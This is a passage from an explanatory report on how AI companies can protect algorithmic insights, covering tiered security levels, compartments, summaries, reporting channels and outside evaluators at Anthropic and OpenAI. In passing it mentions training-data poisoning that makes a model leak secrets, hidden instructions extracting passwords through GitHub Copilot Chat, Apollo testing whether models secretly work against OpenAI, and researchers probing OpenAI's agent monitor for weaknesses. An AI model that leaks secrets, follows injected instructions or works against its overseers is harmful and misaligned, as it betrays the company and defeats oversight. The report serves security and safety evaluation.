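Brass-Gershovich and colleagues started from an earlier RAND framework for protecting model weights and asked twenty experts how to adapt it to protect insights. Ten of them met in San Francisco in May 2025, and the other ten took part remotely in their own time. The experts rated how feasible each attack was for attackers of different strengths and how well defences would work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues then compared the two sets of ratings and revised the levels that looked too weak or too strong.

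The resulting list has 44 attack routes, 38 of them carried over from the work on weights. Five of the six new routes involve talking to people or spying on them. An attacker can learn from former employees, draw secrets out of staff in seemingly innocent conversation, watch or listen from outside a building, plant a device inside it, or read a screen over someone's shoulder. The sixth is to poison a model's training data so that the model later leaks secrets. The experts thought even an amateur with $1,000 could exploit some of the 44 routes, such as exposed passwords and former employees.

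The levels rest on these judgements, and nobody has tested them by comparing leaks at two similar companies, one at level 2 and one at level 3. The panel came mostly from security. Only one of the twenty members had expertise in AI research, and one in AI safety, so few of them would have had to do research under the restrictions they were discussing.

### Why a company can lock up weights but not insights

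Four properties determine how hard an insight is to protect. The first is size, because a person can memorise a short idea but not tens of thousands of lines of code. The others are how many people need access to the insight, where it is kept (in code, in documents or in people's heads), and whether outsiders can observe it by using the finished product.

Model weights are easy to protect on most of these counts. Few people ever need to copy the file, so a company can keep it on servers and off laptops, as RAND's framework for weights requires from its second level up. Larch's first method was harder to protect because it was short and forty people remembered it. Its only advantage was that a customer using the model could not have seen how Larch had ordered the training data. Other insights are revealed by the product itself. For example, once a company sells a model that visibly reasons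 before it answers, every rival knows that the approach works.

### Five levels and one request

Each of RAND's levels is meant to stop a particular class of attacker, and each includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker | Attacker's assumed resources | Some of the measures added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 | Software that detects intrusions |
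| 2 | Professional hacker looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Informal need-to-know, exit procedures, whistleblower protection |
| 3 | Criminal group or insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million (insiders have less money but start inside) | Formal compartments, no personal devices, monitoring of staff behaviour |
| 4 | Leading state agency on a standard operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Separate encryption, marked copies, rules on travel and social media |
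| 5 | The strongest states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | Physically separate teams, no remote work |

Level 3 is the first to cover insiders, so a company at level 2 may keep out most hackers but still have little protection against an engineer who wants to sell what he knows.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues show how the levels differ by following one request through all of them. At an imaginary company, the training team has a recipe for training models with far less computing power than rivals need. Dr. Chen, who works on the team that chooses training data, needs to know how the recipe's savings depend on the data mix.

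With no restrictions, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and an employee saves it on her laptop. At level 1, the company encrypts and logs its communications, but she and every other employee can still open the training team's files. At level 2, she can't open those files, so she asks her manager, who asks the head of the training team, who sends her a summary of how the savings vary with the data.

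At level 3, the recipe is in a compartment with the codeword ALPINE, and her team's work is in another, SUMMIT. ALPINE's owner has to authorise the summary, and a researcher cleared for ALPINE writes it. Software logs the transfer and raises an alert because nothing has gone from ALPINE to SUMMIT before.

Level 4 requires two people to approve the transfer. Each compartment has its own encryption keys, so an attacker who takes over every SUMMIT server still can't read ALPINE's files. Dr. Chen's copy of the summary carries a unique mark, and software limits where she can send any document she bases on it. At level 5, the two teams work in separate shielded facilities, and she doesn't know who works on ALPINE. She applies through an office whose staff can't see technical content. Two ALPINE researchers write the summary, a security officer reviews it, and two people transfer it together on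 a portable drive.

Dr. Chen gets essentially the same information at every level from 2 upwards. The extra steps at higher levels protect the recipe from stronger attackers but slow down every follow-up question. If an answer took an hour at level 2 and a week at level 5, five questions asked one after another would take five hours at level 2 and five weeks at level 5.

Moving from level 1 to level 2 probably gives the most protection for the effort. Suppose an attacker tries every account at Larch, with a 1% chance of getting into each. The attacker has a 95% chance of getting the recipe if all 300 accounts can open it, but only an 11% chance if twelve can.

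### What the higher levels cost

Levels 1 and 2 are mostly ordinary good practice. Level 3 is noticeably inconvenient, but defence contractors already work in much the same way. Level 4 affects people's private lives, since staff have to report certain relationships, follow strict rules on foreign travel and have their publications reviewed. At level 5, staff may have to live on site and would need a government clearance or something like it, which could exclude foreign researchers. Secure buildings and vetting can take years to arrange, so a company that waits for a clear threat will start too late.

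The experts agreed about levels 1 and 2 and the importance of compartments, but disagreed about measures such as soundproofing and electromagnetic shielding. Some with a background in ordinary cybersecurity doubted that these were worth the money, while most from intelligence agencies considered them essential against a hostile state, presumably because each group was thinking of the attackers it knew best.

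The two sides of the argument about productivity largely accepted each other's facts. Experts who wanted strong security generally admitted that it would greatly reduce productivity, and those who stressed this loss generally didn't deny that strong security was needed. They disagreed about whether a particular company's secrets were worth so much disruption. The study couldn't settle that because its authors chose not to put a value on any insight.

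### Access lists and headcounts

Access lists suit code and documents, because software can block anyone who isn't on the list, but they do less to prevent leaks in conversation. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post published by Redwood Research in May 2026, Buck Shlegeris writes that researchers at AI companies occasionally tell him things that seem to be important secrets, without his asking. An access list can't stop such a conversation, but a shorter list means fewer people know secrets they could reveal.

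A list also can't remove what people remember when they join a rival. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that former employees may not realise that something they know is a secret. A good engineer who has learned to order data in a certain way will probably do it again in the next job. An exit interview that names the techniques the engineer is not allowed to use takes little effort, and it at least prevents the engineer from claiming ignorance later.

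Headcount estimates are also less reliable when people move between companies. At the invented rate of 0.1% a year, the eleven people who stay on Heron carry a combined risk of about 1.1% a year. If the twelfth joins a competitor and has a 20% chance of passing on the method, that person adds far more risk than the other eleven together. Larch can still use headcounts to compare two versions of an access list, as long as it separately counts people who are about to leave.

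Access lists do the most damage to research that combines fields. A new training method may depend on the data, the chips and the model's design, and someone who knows only one of these can't see how they interact. Larch could do what Los Alamos did and put everyone who works on one hard problem in a single compartment, where they can discuss it freely. Any one of them could then leak the whole method, so this makes sense only for a small group.

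### Marked copies

In RAND's level 4 version of Dr. Chen's story, leaked material would lead back to a specific transfer, recipient and date if it surfaced at a competitor or online. That is too optimistic for most insights. Dr. Chen could explain the summary in conversation, and a rival that received the file would have no reason to release it. Marks are more useful for things that people have to copy whole, such as datasets and weights that the company gives to partners.

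Canary traps can fail at an AI company if its internal AI assistant can search a suspect's documents. The assistant may repeat a planted false result to the suspect's colleagues, and a leak of that result would then no longer identify one person as the source.

### Summaries

Of the methods in this report, sanitised summaries fit AI development best, because most people who ask about a technique need to know what it does, not how it works. Dr. Chen, for example, could choose her data without knowing the recipe. Summaries also limit what staff can take to a new employer.

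These protection methods work badly for very short insights. If Larch had told its data team that savings depended heavily on the order of the data, it would have revealed most of its first method. In such cases Larch has to choose between giving the person full access and saying only "use this file as it is".

People also write summaries to answer only the question they have in mind. The ALPINE researcher doesn't know what Dr. Chen knows about data, so he may leave out the detail that would have alerted her to a problem. When work requires expertise from two fields, it is usually better to admit one person from the second field to the compartment for a few weeks than to exchange twenty summaries.

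### Reporting channels

RAND includes whistleblower protection at level 2, among the cheap measures. RAND's version covers reports of security concerns, including abuses by insiders, but a company can use the same channel for reports of dangerous models. The tests that marked copies fail matter less for a reporting channel, because a short idea is easy to explain to an ethics officer and former employees can use the channel too if the company lets them.

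Reporting concerns to a regulator becomes harder at the higher security levels. An employee who has to declare her relationships and travel and go through security screening at the door can hardly visit a regulator without her employer finding out. Level 5 also forbids staff from discussing insights outside approved areas. A company that adopted this rule would need a written exception for regulators and lawyers, because American law gives employees some protection when they talk to either.

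### AI assistants that can read everything

An internal AI assistant can reveal secrets to employees whom a careful access list excludes. Suppose Larch lets its assistant search all the company's code to improve its answers. An engineer outside Heron asks how to make a slow training job cheaper, and the assistant suggests the Heron method. The engineer has broken no rule and may not know that the answer was secret. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that security staff at frontier companies see this as a growing risk.

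Larch can prevent this by letting the assistant search only the files that the engineer using it has permission to open. That doesn't help if Larch has trained the assistant on Heron's code, because the method is then in the model's weights and Larch can't reliably stop the model from revealing it to users who lack permission. Larch should therefore keep restricted material out of the training data of any widely used model, or train a separate model for use inside the compartment.

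Attackers can also exploit coding assistants. In 2025 researchers showed that an attacker could use hidden instructions to extract code and passwords from private projects through a flaw in GitHub Copilot Chat. At level 4, RAND's framework bans coding assistants that don't run locally. This would be a considerable sacrifice for a company whose engineers rely on such tools, but the company could instead ban them only in its most sensitive compartments.

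Even an assistant that respects permissions can help someone work out a secret. The summaries Larch wrote for its data, finance and training staff each reveal a little about Heron. A person would need time and some luck to collect them all, but an assistant could take seconds to combine every summary the user is allowed to read. Larch can check for this by using an ordinary employee's account to ask the assistant to guess the method.

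The tool that OpenAI reportedly uses to find leakers raises a similar difficulty. If it can search documents and messages across the company, anyone who can query it is in effect on every access list. Larch would want to limit such a tool to very few people, log every query they make, and block it from searching the ethics office's files.

### How much is secrecy worth?

The case for strict protection starts with the value of better algorithms, which halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language models about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A thief can use a stolen technique to improve every model they train afterwards, while stolen weights provide only one model. Some techniques also improve a finished model cheaply, so a small group could use one to make a freely available model more dangerous.

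Larch's first method cut the cost of a training run by a third, equivalent to getting one and a half times as much computing for the same money. At a threefold improvement each year, the whole field gains that much in about four and a half months. If rivals would find something equally good in that time, protecting the method for five years makes little sense. A thief also needs chips, data and skilled staff to use a technique. DeepSeek reported spending only $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of its V3 model, but analysts put its total hardware spending at well over $500 million.

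Buck Shlegeris estimated the value of inside information by asking how far into the future he would have to see, as an outsider, to learn as much that helps with AI safety as he would by joining a frontier company. He guessed 2.5 months, and company staff he asked gave similar answers. He thinks the most valuable inside information is about how companies train models to behave safely and how their leaders react to bad news, followed by early knowledge of what new models can do. He considers algorithmic secrets the least important for safety.

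If he is right, a company could guard its algorithms closely and still tell outsiders most of what they need to judge its safety. But his estimate doesn't show that algorithmic secrets have little commercial value, because he wasn't estimating that. It is also a guess by one person, though one who hears more gossip than most outsiders. He cites the strength of openly released models as evidence that companies have few big secrets. But he concedes that these models probably learned from the output of secret ones, which would make the open models' developers seem to have better algorithms than they do.

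His ranking has exceptions too, and he names some of them. OpenAI kept its first reasoning model secret for about ten months, and training models to reason in writing turned out to matter a great deal for safety. He also wishes he knew whether current training methods pressure models to make their written reasoning look good. The dispute over Astra's design was about this kind of secret, because a technique that makes a model more capable may also make its reasoning harder to check.

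He expects the gap between insiders and outsiders to shrink in the short term because competition forces companies to release models quickly. If one company pulled far ahead, however, it would have less reason to release anything, and outsiders might know least when they most needed to know. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on whether spreading insights is good or bad for society. The answer surely differs between an insight that makes chips run faster and one that helps a beginner design a weapon, so a company should grade each insight separately.

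### Who is left to notice a danger?

The formula for the chance of a leak also gives the chance that somebody notices a fault. If each person who knows a method has a 5% chance of spotting a hidden danger in it, the chance that at least one person spots it is 95% with sixty people but only 46% with twelve. Cutting the access list from sixty people to twelve reduces the risk of a leak about fivefold, but makes it more likely than not that everyone misses the danger.

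Larch can do better by choosing whom it admits. Suppose Heron had ten researchers and engineers who each had a 5% chance of spotting the danger, and two safety testers who each had a 30% chance because their job is to look for faults. The chance that at least one of them spots the danger would be 71%. Without the testers, Larch would need 24 researchers and engineers to reach the same chance, and the risk of a leak would be twice as high. The percentages are invented, and people trained in the same way tend to miss the same things, but the example supports giving scarce places to people who look for faults.

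Some dangers, like the uranium hazard at Oak Ridge, can be recognised only by someone who knows about the work in more than one compartment. At least one safety reviewer at Larch should therefore have access to every compartment. RAND's level 5 forbids this for the most sensitive compartments, because a single disloyal reviewer could take everything. A company can lower that risk by having the reviewer read on site with a colleague present. Without such a reviewer, it relies on each team to recognise dangers that arise partly in another team's work.

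A safety reviewer also needs a way to challenge a refusal. At Larch, the project's lead must give written reasons within a week, and the reviewer can then appeal to a director who doesn't depend on the project's success.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed

Outside evaluators also need access but have less power to insist on it. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed independent evaluators in the company and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised evaluators "employee-like access".

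As of 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication in their negotiations, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public*. They feared evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. The parties discussed having company staff watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve whole reports.

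On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had laptops, desks and access similar to that of its own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Its other evaluators have less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish. Another evaluator, Faculty, belongs to the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays Faculty directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

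OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research will test whether models could secretly work against OpenAI and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. Transluce will check the quality of OpenAI's own safety tests. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

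The two agreements with the most published detail differ a good deal.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Anything OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons |
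| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance |
| Publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
| If they disagree | METR can object publicly without revealing the passage | Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions |

Critics say that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's Slack messages. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the projects but notes that none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October also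 consider the programme a retreat. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet and that the company expects to deepen these relationships over time.

Outside researchers can get results even with limited access. On 22 October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents, and had found several new weaknesses.

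### Terms that could work

A written scope should list what evaluators may see, what they may not, and which messaging apps they may use. Anthropic's short list of exclusions includes model architecture, which may determine whether anyone can follow a model's reasoning. Anthropic worries about sharing such details because evaluators may also work for other companies. It says it generally tries to share them after an internal review if the stakes justify it, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. A supervised reading room would be a reasonable compromise, since an evaluator doesn't need a copy of a design to check whether it hides reasoning.

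The scope should also allow enough time. The outside team that investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days at OpenAI in total. It had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which often missed key details or got them wrong, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

Evaluators need named contacts who can find a file or explain a result, and staff benefit from knowing who has permission to talk. But employees who aren't on the list should also be able to talk to evaluators. If an OpenAI employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an employee with a serious worry would have to reveal herself to her employer first. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, but that request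 also identifies the person. METR has proposed private interviews instead. Larch's agreement would let any employee speak privately to an evaluator about a danger, and would include a written promise not to punish her for it, because American law doesn't protect her. Such promises may take time to work at OpenAI. Balesni wrote in a post on X, quoted in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), that his former colleagues worry about searches of their personal phones for messages to third parties.

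Where possible, the company and the evaluators should agree on redactions by category before the evaluators find anything. Otherwise the company will decide what counts as a trade secret when it already knows which findings are embarrassing. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI can't redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. However, Apollo can't publish anything it learned from staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may at least report the refusal.

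Rules on redaction cover only what a company removes from a text, so they miss evidence it never included. When METR (2025) reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it saw the redacted passages and judged the redactions justified on balance. A later Anthropic report contained no redactions but relied heavily on unpublished evidence. In METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the reviewers said they had not considered whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. Larch's evaluators could name any important evidence missing from a public report, without describing its contents.

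Finally, evaluators need a way to appeal. METR's right to object in public puts some pressure on Anthropic, but readers can't tell which side is right about a passage they haven't seen. Larch and its evaluator could choose a retired judge in advance, have her sign the evaluators' confidentiality agreement, and give her ten days to decide whether a disputed passage is a trade secret. She would cost far less than a lawsuit, and only one more person would learn the secret.
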